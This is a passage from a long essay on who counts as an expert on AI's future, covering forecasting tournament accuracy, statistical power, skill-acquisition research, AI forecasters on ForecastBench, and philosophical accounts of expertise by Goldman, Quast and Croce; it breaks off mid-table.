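The experts did much better on these four questions, though neither group did well. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters also came closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. This is some reason not to treat the AI results as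 proof that the experts understood AI better.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

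Both groups therefore had expertise on short-range questions, according to a reliability account that compares experts with most people. But two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions. Even so, anyone with past data could have matched the experts by applying such a rule, which makes it hard to credit the experts with special reliability on these questions. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend.

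The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had been mostly worried, or mostly unworried, others would have had a reason to move their own estimates in that direction. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe.

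One possible reason is that people on opposite sides of the long-range dispute expected similar things in the short run. The tournament's report noted surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When two people make the same prediction, the outcome can't distinguish between them.

A later survey supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who made predictions about 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. For example, they predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They greatly underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion a year from three leading AI companies when the figure reached $30.4 billion. People who expected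 machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later.

Epoch AI's explanation is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AI is decades from replacing workers, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in roughly this way. More benchmark forecasts would show which of them predicts scores better, but not which is right about what those scores imply about when AI will replace workers.

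### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

A near-zero correlation could also arise because 38 questions are too few to show who is accurate. Suppose the true difference between two forecasters is 0.02 in average Brier score, and that the difference on individual questions varies around this average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Statisticians commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of seeing one where there is none. The number of questions needed is then about

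*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8, come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With only 38 questions, the smallest difference that the test would reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.2 / √38, or about 0.09. That is a very large difference, equal to the gap between someone who always says 50%, and so scores 0.25, and someone who scores 0.16.

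This assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. One surprisingly good model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on one question has a correlation of just 0.1 with the difference on any other, 38 questions provide only as much information as about eight independent ones (38 / (1 + 37 × 0.1)). The smallest detectable difference then rises to about 0.2, which is nearly the whole difference in score between perfect foresight and always saying 50%. Asking 784 questions about AI in 2050 would therefore help much less than asking 784 independent questions, since most of the answers would depend on the same few facts about how the technology develops.

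Errors in measuring accuracy also pull correlations towards zero. Some of the tournament's most accurate participants were probably just lucky, which would hide any modest link between real skill and views about risk. The result is good evidence against a strong link but weak evidence against a modest one.

The same difficulty arises in contests with ordinary questions, where a season of questions may not reveal a small gap in skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, but if the teams had been equally good, a gap at least that large would have appeared by chance about 93% of the time. A season can reveal a large gap, as it did in the spring of 2025, when the professionals' lead was about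 20 points and statistically significant.

Individual reputations are even less secure. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In March she judged that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Coming third was evidence of skill, but it did not guarantee that she would keep up with an accelerating trend.

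### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Asking more questions, more often, would help in checking the reliability of short-range forecasts. The monthly panel described earlier, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, will collect such forecasts over three years. Its organisers repeat some questions to see how opinions change. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. Someone relying on a single panelist would therefore get a rather different picture depending on which one they picked.

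Results so far mostly show the panel underestimating AI. Todd, a panelist, published his own comparison in October 2026. Most panelists had expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

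The panel did worse on FrontierMath than the 421 mostly junior forecasters, who were almost exactly right about the same benchmark a year ahead. But those forecasters were far off on revenue, so their FrontierMath result doesn't establish that they are the real experts. Both groups' errors also tended to run in the same direction. If one mistaken belief about the speed of progress caused most of the panel's errors, those errors are closer to one failure than to four or five separate ones.

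How wrong a forecast looks can depend on the deadline in the question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the solution came more than thirteen years before 2040. In the summer of 2026, by Alexander's account, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that this would happen that year. Their score would be 0.90, close to the worst possible. A fairer test would score each person's probabilities for every year, instead of for a single date that the organisers happened to choose.

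The panel's organisers have also had trouble with wording. One early question, about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, in effect asked panelists to predict what other panelists would think. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as direct forecasts in *Introducing LEAP*, then corrected it after readers objected. Predicting events and predicting colleagues' opinions are different tasks, although some researchers hope that skill at one indicates skill at the other.

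### Substitutes for a track record

In the 2022 tournament, organisers scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts, which they called intersubjective accuracy. These predictions can be scored immediately, even for questions about 2100. Participants who scored well gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. That result supports the lower estimates only if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be good at predicting events. It could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical opinions will tend to score well whether or not the typical opinion is right.

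Another approach is to look for early signs on which the two sides disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, divided into a worried group that gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptical group that gave 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This approach assumes that people can tell today which events bear on the long-range risk, and that they will change their minds as much as they say they will.

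Even a very good question of this kind would leave the groups far apart. Suppose some event before 2030 is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If it happened, the sceptics should raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group should raise theirs from 20% to about 71%. For the sceptics to reach 20%, the event would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe.

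People who write detailed scenarios can check the early predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* for *AI 2027*, their scenario of AI advancing from coding assistants to superintelligence within about three years. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method, since the original analysis already gave 75% when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final advance from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

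Grading a scenario in this way is more informative than waiting, and few forecasters make predictions that allow it. But the early results are evidence about the later predictions only if both test the same ideas. In *AI 2027* the dramatic events of the last year follow from AI taking over AI research, which had barely begun in 2025, so a scenario like this could be right about the first two years of benchmark scores and wrong about everything after that.

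Researchers can also test forecasters for consistency without waiting for outcomes. If a person's probability already reflects all of their evidence, they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise it, because they could make that revision now. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that someone is reacting too slowly to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 people on the expert panel gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers the following spring, using a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. The average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues note a larger change in the surveys of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next.

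Two shifts in the same direction suggest a flaw in the forecasting, but one run of surprising news could produce them even among forecasters who reason well. A longer series would be more convincing. The test also assumes that consistent forecasters are accurate, but someone who says 5% every year will pass even if that figure is wrong.

Researchers could instead look for a world in which long-range forecasts resolve quickly. Alexander describes a plan at the institute to test AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see a range of outcomes instead of a single history. The plan is meant to show whether AI systems that are good at ordinary forecasts are also good at predicting the effects of a particular decision. The same method could supply hundreds of independent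 long-range forecasts to check, which the real world can't. It assumes that accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead in the game in the same way as it does in reality, which is doubtful for unprecedented technology because the game's designers have already decided what players can invent.

The institute's main plan is to wait for more of the tournament's questions to resolve, some in 2030 and others in 2050. Researchers can then check whether the people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight and then over twenty-eight. One of the questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. Waiting is the only one of the substitutes that directly tests whether short-range skill lasts. It relies on the assumption that what held for AI in the 2020s will hold for whatever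 exists later, and even a strong link between accuracy at two years and at twenty-eight would leave forecasts for the last fifty years before 2100 unchecked.

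## Expertise as a skill acquired through practice

Psychologists who study expertise have mostly observed people such as chess masters, violinists and nurses, and asked how they became so good. The same approach could be useful for AI forecasting, because even if nobody can check a forecast for decades, people can already ask whether the forecaster has had the kind of practice that usually produces skill.

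There is also a philosophical argument for looking at practice. Watson notes in *Expertise and Cognition* that psychological research casts doubt on the division between practical and cognitive expertise. Even in mathematics or art history, experts do more than recall facts. They see how pieces of information connect, use the connections to solve problems, and adapt their solutions to new problems. On Watson's own account, experts have become highly competent in a domain through rigorous training.

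The skill account fits Newton better than Goldman's definition does, because Newton was very good at solving problems in physics, regardless of what later physicists thought of his theory. Franz Gall also had years of practice at reading skulls, but practice makes someone an expert only if it improves their performance. A skill account therefore has to specify what the task is and how people get better at it.

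### The Dreyfus model

Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, divided the path to expertise into five stages. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates them with the example of driving:

1. Novices follow rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as shifting into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10.
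2. Advanced beginners also respond to things they have learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. Competent drivers notice more than they can handle, so they choose what to concentrate on. On a motorway exit they attend to their speed, then work out whether to brake.
4. Proficient drivers feel at once that they are going too fast on a wet bend, but still have to decide what to do about it.
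5. Experts see immediately both what matters and what to do. The driver's foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) describe a sixth stage, mastery, which highly motivated people can reach.

According to Dreyfus, people who stick to rules for safety never get past the third stage. To go further, they have to care about their successes and mistakes and let themselves be affected by them. The Dreyfus brothers tested how little an expert needs to calculate by having the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that Kaplan could play well without conscious analysis, though he was only one player and might have played better with time to think.

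By one estimate, an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, whereas nobody has ever seen transformative AI arrive. Dreyfus accepts that experts in an unfamiliar situation calculate from rules and facts, much as beginners do. An engineer may have excellent intuitions about why a training run is failing, but a strong feeling that AI will soon outperform human researchers isn't the kind of intuition Dreyfus's model describes.

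### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that experience alone was not enough to make someone an expert. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their performance by 58% to 97% within 20 weeks, once their employer offered a bonus for it. What people need is deliberate practice, meaning activities that someone has designed specially to improve performance. It works best under these conditions:

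- The learner is motivated to pay attention and make an effort.
- The task suits what the learner already knows.
- The learner gets immediate and informative feedback.
- The learner repeats the same task or similar ones.

Ideally, a teacher also diagnoses errors and chooses the next exercise. Ordinary work rarely provides all this, because mistakes can have serious consequences and people stick to methods they trust. A baseball batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length. Ericsson later wrote that people may not improve further by doing routine work proficiently.

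Ericsson and colleagues found that people in well-established fields need around ten years of intense preparation to reach an international level. In their best-known study, of violinists in Germany, the more skilled groups estimated that they had done more deliberate practice. Malcolm Gladwell's "10,000-hour rule" probably came from this study of 40 violinists, according to South China Morning Post's *Top psychologist says there's only one way to become the best*, but Ericsson rejected the rule because repeating an activity for that long isn't enough to reach the top. The violinists estimated their practice from memory, and talented children may practise more because they are already doing well.

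The main challenge to Ericsson came from Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, who combined the results of earlier studies. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, restates the results, which cover more than 11,000 people:

| Activity | Share of variance in performance that deliberate practice explained |
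|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

Practice explained about 12% of the variance in performance overall, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). That percentage is a squared correlation. The correlation itself was about 0.5 for games, which is substantial, and less than 0.1 for professions.

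Some of the unexplained variance is presumably measurement error, and defenders of Ericsson want researchers to measure the quality of practice as well as its length. Performance is also harder to measure in a profession than in chess, so the low figure does not show that professional training is useless. But it does suggest that hours of practice are a poor credential for AI forecasters, whose work is more like a profession than a game.

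### Tasks that people can learn

Daniel Kahneman became known for exposing errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how well firefighters use intuition. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that skilled intuition needs an environment with regular cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Intensive care nurses can learn to spot infections in newborns before blood tests do, because the babies show early signs. Traders can't learn to pick stocks this way, because prices already reflect any useful public information.

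Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked" environments. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of tasks. His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals' expertise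 is uneven in this way.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, used the following list of task features, which draws on Shanteau's work and on Kahneman and Klein's:

| Good expert performance | Poor expert performance |
|---|---|
| What the expert judges stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
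| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Experts can break the problem into parts | They cannot |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts should be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The task's only clearly favourable feature was that people expect such forecasts to contain errors, and the lack of feedback was especially damaging. Forecasters could improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts, practising on related tasks that do give feedback, or building an explicit model and using it to produce the forecast. Some forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's review had done so, but a surprising number had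 not, and some relied only on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but not when it requires a new idea. Many forecasters had predicted that human-level AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough. They assumed that no further insight was needed, often without giving a reason.

The list is a helpful warning, but *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, points out that it doesn't show how much harder AI's arrival is to predict than other things. A task can also move from one column of the list to another. Since 2012, researchers have created many AI benchmarks, so forecasters now get far more feedback on the short-range parts of the problem.

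Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated forecasts, which two other researchers had gathered from the literature, and reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, which seemed to confirm their pessimism. But Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread their spreadsheet. They had treated a column showing whether a forecast relied on expert authority as a record of whether the forecaster was an expert, so they counted several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of forecasts by people working specifically on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data were sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which is right. The error doesn't affect the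 argument from task features, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet.

### Forecasting as the skill

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expertise as leading to superior performance that a person can reproduce. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can reproduce a successful forecast of its arrival. Forecasters have to practise on something else, most obviously forecasting in general or working on AI. Either way, the skill has to carry over to a new task, and it often doesn't. For example, experts remember typical material from their field far better than other people do, but Ericsson and colleagues report that this advantage disappears when researchers rearrange the material at random.

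The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done much of the research on general forecasting. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" even meant. Tetlock then asked political experts, who averaged 12 years' experience, to give probabilities to three possible outcomes of each situation. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they beat undergraduates but barely did better than someone who always gave each outcome one chance in three. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate, but their style of thinking mattered. "Foxes", who draw on many small ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

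These experts had a lot of experience but probably little deliberate practice, since few political analysts state probabilities and then count how often they were right. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* (2019) includes Tetlock's estimate that experts who were 85% confident were right only about 65% to 70% of the time.

Practice with feedback gave better results. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. A team of volunteers led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. In randomised experiments during the tournament, about an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning made volunteers' forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. The training taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Working in teams also improved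 accuracy.

An hour of training is very little compared with Ericsson's ten years of practice, which suggests that part of forecasting skill consists of a few rules that people can learn quickly, as Dreyfus's novices do. But the rules are not the whole skill, because the best volunteers, who became the first superforecasters, were much more accurate than the others.

### AI systems on ForecastBench

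AI systems provide another kind of evidence about what forecasting skill consists of, because their developers can describe the steps the systems follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares these systems with superforecasters. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the others from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

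In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. In preliminary results for the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

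The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. In the Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, which used current human forecasts, the professional and AI teams were almost level, though Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

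An AI system can also do well on market questions by copying the market. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had beaten the price they received by a statistically significant margin, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than staying close to the market price.

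Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before giving a final probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a general-purpose model plus a program that guides it through a long research process. Dreyfus's expert, by contrast, acts without calculating. These designs suggest that general reasoning, careful research and combining several opinions account for much of the skill of short-range forecasting. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models may have absorbed something like an expert's intuition from their training data.

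These results may also have little bearing on transformative AI. Some benchmark questions are about ordinary things, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives chess players' ratings and podcast rankings as examples from ForecastBench and the Metaculus series. A forecaster who relies on well-informed crowds also needs a crowd that is usually right, and nobody has shown that one exists for the catastrophe question.

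### Building and evaluating AI as the skill

People who build AI systems practise every day, under conditions that mostly favour developing skill. They make many similar decisions and can measure the results, often quickly. They also pick up unwritten knowledge from colleagues. They are therefore likely to become very good at building AI.

AI engineers practise judging which change will improve a model or why a system has failed. This is different from judging when AI will outperform the best researchers, and an engineer can do it for ten years without once forecasting when something will happen. In an interview quoted in the Psychology of Technology Institute's article on forecasting, Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that people with very deep knowledge of a field can still be very bad at forecasting it.

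Knowledge of AI still helps with some forecasts. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, although the groups were about equally accurate overall. People who evaluate new models may have the best opportunity to learn, if they write down what they expect before each test. Someone who did this for dozens of tasks with every new model, and then studied their wrong predictions, would meet most of Ericsson's conditions. They would combine both kinds of practice and have a better claim to skill at forecasting AI than a generalist who ignores the technology or an engineer who never makes predictions.

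### The four test questions

Such a person could become an expert on the benchmark question, since there are enough benchmarks to make many similar predictions each year. The skill could still go out of date, because habits learned while progress is slow will produce forecasts that are too low when progress speeds up.

People can practise only parts of forecasting when AI will overtake researchers. They can predict the length of task AI will be able to complete next year, or how much it will speed up a particular kind of experiment, and find out whether they were right. But nobody has repeatedly combined such estimates into a date for AI overtaking researchers and then received feedback, so a person might be skilled at making each estimate and still be a beginner at combining them.

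Nobody has had relevant practice at answering the catastrophe question as a whole. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, warned that an expert in AI is not necessarily an expert "in reasoning about human extinction". Kahneman and Klein call long-term forecasting of large historical developments impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This is a strong argument against predicting particular events decades ahead. It is a weaker argument against giving a rough probability, which doesn't require knowing how history will unfold, but it gives no reason to think practice has made anyone good at that either.

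The safety-method question is harder to classify. Researchers who try to defeat safety methods can become highly skilled with today's models because they quickly see whether they have made the model misbehave. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding has unexpected damage. The firefighters are skilled, but they have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves. Systems more capable than people could put safety researchers in the same position.

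The feedback could even mislead researchers. If a method works only because current models are too weak to get round it, each successful test will make researchers more confident in a method that will later fail. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise, so the most skilled safety researchers may be the first to notice when their experience no longer applies, though they would need to do so before anyone relied on the method.

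## Expertise as the ability to help laypeople or to advance research

Functional accounts define experts by what they are for, as one might define a screwdriver. This addresses why people want experts, which practice doesn't explain even if it explains how people become skilled. Goldman proposed a functional definition in 2018, which Croce takes as a starting point. On this definition, someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out a range of tasks that those people could not manage alone. Experts do this by passing on their distinctive knowledge or skills. Goldman also kept the truth-linked definition, but used it to explain where this capacity comes from.

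The philosopher Christian Quast, in *Expertise*, asks why people would need the word "expert" at all. His answer is that everyone has more aims than time and ability to pursue them, so people need a way of picking out others who can help. He concludes that expertise is a relation of service between an expert, a client and a range of tasks. Experts must meet five conditions:

- They are more competent than some relevant comparison group.
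- They are competent enough to serve their clients reliably.
- They succeed fairly easily at tasks that a relevant group of people finds difficult.
- Their success is to their own credit.
- They are responsible for doing the job.

On this view, surprisingly, a chess grandmaster who never teaches is highly competent but not an expert, because playing well serves no client. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, probably isn't an expert either.

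Someone can have the role of an expert without being one. Quast (2018), in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise*, imagines Kobe, a recognised translator from Swahili who delivers brilliant translations but secretly has freelancers do all of them. Kobe's clients get what they want, but he can't translate Swahili. Someone who collects other people's AI forecasts and presents them as their own judgement is in much the same position.

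### Understanding as well as true beliefs

Croce tries to state the strongest version of the view that the function of experts is to help laypeople before arguing against it. Anyone would count Skyler, an excellent chemist presenting her results at an international conference, as an expert. But if the function of experts is to help the people around them, then Emma, the textbook reader among the faith healer's followers, is also an expert. This kind of account therefore does not need a minimum standard.

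Expertise needs more than true beliefs, as the example of Denny is meant to show. Denny is a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, whose brother has to sit a physiology exam. The examiners have published the 10,000 questions they will choose from, so Denny memorises every answer and supplies the right ones on the day. He has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people and has certainly helped his brother, but he is not a physiologist.

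Croce thinks Denny lacks understanding, which means grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Croce says understanding has three dimensions. Breadth is the ability to fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs. Depth is the number of beliefs and of non-trivial connections between them. Significance is the ability to see which ones matter. On this view, experts must understand their domain better than most people do. This would explain why memorising every AI benchmark score doesn't make someone an expert on AI, which was hard to explain by counting true beliefs, as Goldman does.

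Grundmann objects that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to many hard problems without proofs, and so was an expert without understanding. The example isn't decisive, because a person may see how mathematical results are connected before being able to prove any of them.

Understanding is harder to define when the subject is the future of AI. Croce describes it partly as grasping true information about the domain, and partly as grasping its background assumptions, main questions and available answers. Someone can know all the rival answers about AI risk, and what each one assumes, without knowing which is right. This knowledge is useful, but Franz Gall presumably had the same kind of knowledge about phrenology, which is false. A person who understands the debate about advanced AI may still not understand how advanced AI would behave.

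### Croce's argument for the research-oriented account

With understanding in place of true beliefs, Croce's argument runs as follows:

1. A functional definition should say what experts are for and what people need in order to do it, and the two should match.
2. If experts are for helping laypeople, the best candidate for what they need is a better understanding of the domain than most people have.
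3. Understanding isn't enough for helping. A person may understand a subject deeply but misjudge what a listener already knows, or give answers that are far too complicated.
4. Nor does helping require it. A grandmother with a vague grasp of zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe, and a beginner in Portuguese can teach a friend who speaks none.
5. The grandmother and the beginner aren't experts, so the ability to help laypeople doesn't make someone an expert.
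6. A reclusive chemist who makes discoveries but can't explain anything to outsiders is an expert, so experts don't need that ability.
7. The ability to contribute to the progress of a field sorts these cases correctly. The chemist has it, and the grandmother and the beginner don't.

Croce concludes that experts are people who can advance their field. They need understanding and research virtues, such as curiosity, creativity and perseverance.

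The best reply is that Croce reads "helping" too narrowly. Goldman requires an expert to be able to help with a variety of problems, and the grandmother can probably manage only a few. Quast's difficulty condition also excludes her. In his example, a man who reads a recipe for Bolognese sauce aloud to his wife is not an expert, because hardly anyone finds that hard. Likewise, most adults could say roughly how fish breathe. The beginner in Portuguese is not competent enough to do most of what a client would want.

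The reclusive chemist is no problem either if clients need not be laypeople. Quast notes that scientists can be experts for each other, and the chemist's publications help other chemists do things they couldn't do before. Croce anticipated part of this reply and objected that it would broaden "helping" so much that the chemist and the grandmother would no longer share any particular ability. But if the grandmother isn't an expert, the two don't need to share one.

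The research-oriented account also has difficulties. Grundmann points out that mathematicians have greatly advanced biology without being experts in it, and that a wine expert may have no science to advance. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, accepts that anyone who can contribute to a field is an expert in it, but doubts that every expert can contribute. Someone might understand a subject well enough to teach it at a university but lack the creativity for research.

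Croce's later reply to Quast, *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints* (2019), distinguishes "domain-oriented" experts, who include both practitioners and innovators, from "novice-oriented" experts, such as teachers and science popularisers, who help laypeople understand. This distinction seems right because explaining a subject and advancing it are different jobs, and people want both done.

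Croce still rejects making expertise depend on who the client is. Quast is willing to call his father-in-law an expert because he can mend the leaking pipe in Quast's home. Croce replies that his own aunt would then be an expert too, since she helps the inhabitants of a small village like and comment on Facebook posts. In *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work*, Quast (2020) argues that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends partly on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim. "Emma is an expert" could then be true by her neighbours' standards and false by a hospital's. That may well be how people use the word, but Croce warns that the more the label depends on context, the more likely people are to trust someone they shouldn't.

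### An adviser who can explain AI risk but not advance the subject

Suppose a minister's adviser has read the main work on AI risk, explains it clearly and notices when the minister has misunderstood, but has never produced an argument or a result of her own and probably couldn't. On Croce's original account, the adviser isn't an expert.

On Goldman's account, whether the adviser is an expert depends on what the minister needs. The adviser can explain why researchers disagree, or what assumptions a company's safety claim rests on, so she is an expert on those matters. If the minister wants the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the adviser helps only if the figure she passes on is good, and nobody can tell whether it is.

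Quast allows that an expert may also help clients by persuading them to give up an aim that can't be achieved, such as finding the Holy Grail. An adviser may be doing an expert's job if she convinces the minister to plan for a range of years instead of asking for the exact year in which AI will outperform the best researchers. But she has to be right that nobody can supply the exact year, and judging that takes some knowledge of the subject.

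Fileva's own requirement is that experts be able to form justified beliefs about their subject without relying entirely on what other experts tell them. This gives a practical way to tell a good adviser from a good messenger. Suppose a new paper on AI risk comes out the night before a meeting, and nobody has commented on it yet. An adviser who can judge for herself whether its argument works has some expertise, even if she never publishes anything. If she has to wait for researchers to react, she is only relaying their expertise, though unlike Kobe she may be open about it.

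The minister could also ask a chatbot. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than a particular user to know about some subject. An expert must also meet an absolute standard. Quast denies that computer systems can be experts, because they deserve no credit for their successes and nobody can hold them responsible. This matters if "expert" is partly a term of praise, but much less to a minister who just wants a clear explanation. However, Lange thinks users should hold back from deferring to a system on questions outside the domain in which someone has validated it, and nobody has validated any system on forecasts of AI decades ahead.

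### What progress looks like before anyone knows the answers

Croce's original definition says that experts can contribute to progress by offering "true answers to the questions under dispute". Chemists can often check an answer within months. Of the four test questions, only the benchmark question works like that. People can still make other kinds of progress on all four, for example:

| | Posing a better question | Ruling out an argument | Building a measurement | Confirming an answer |
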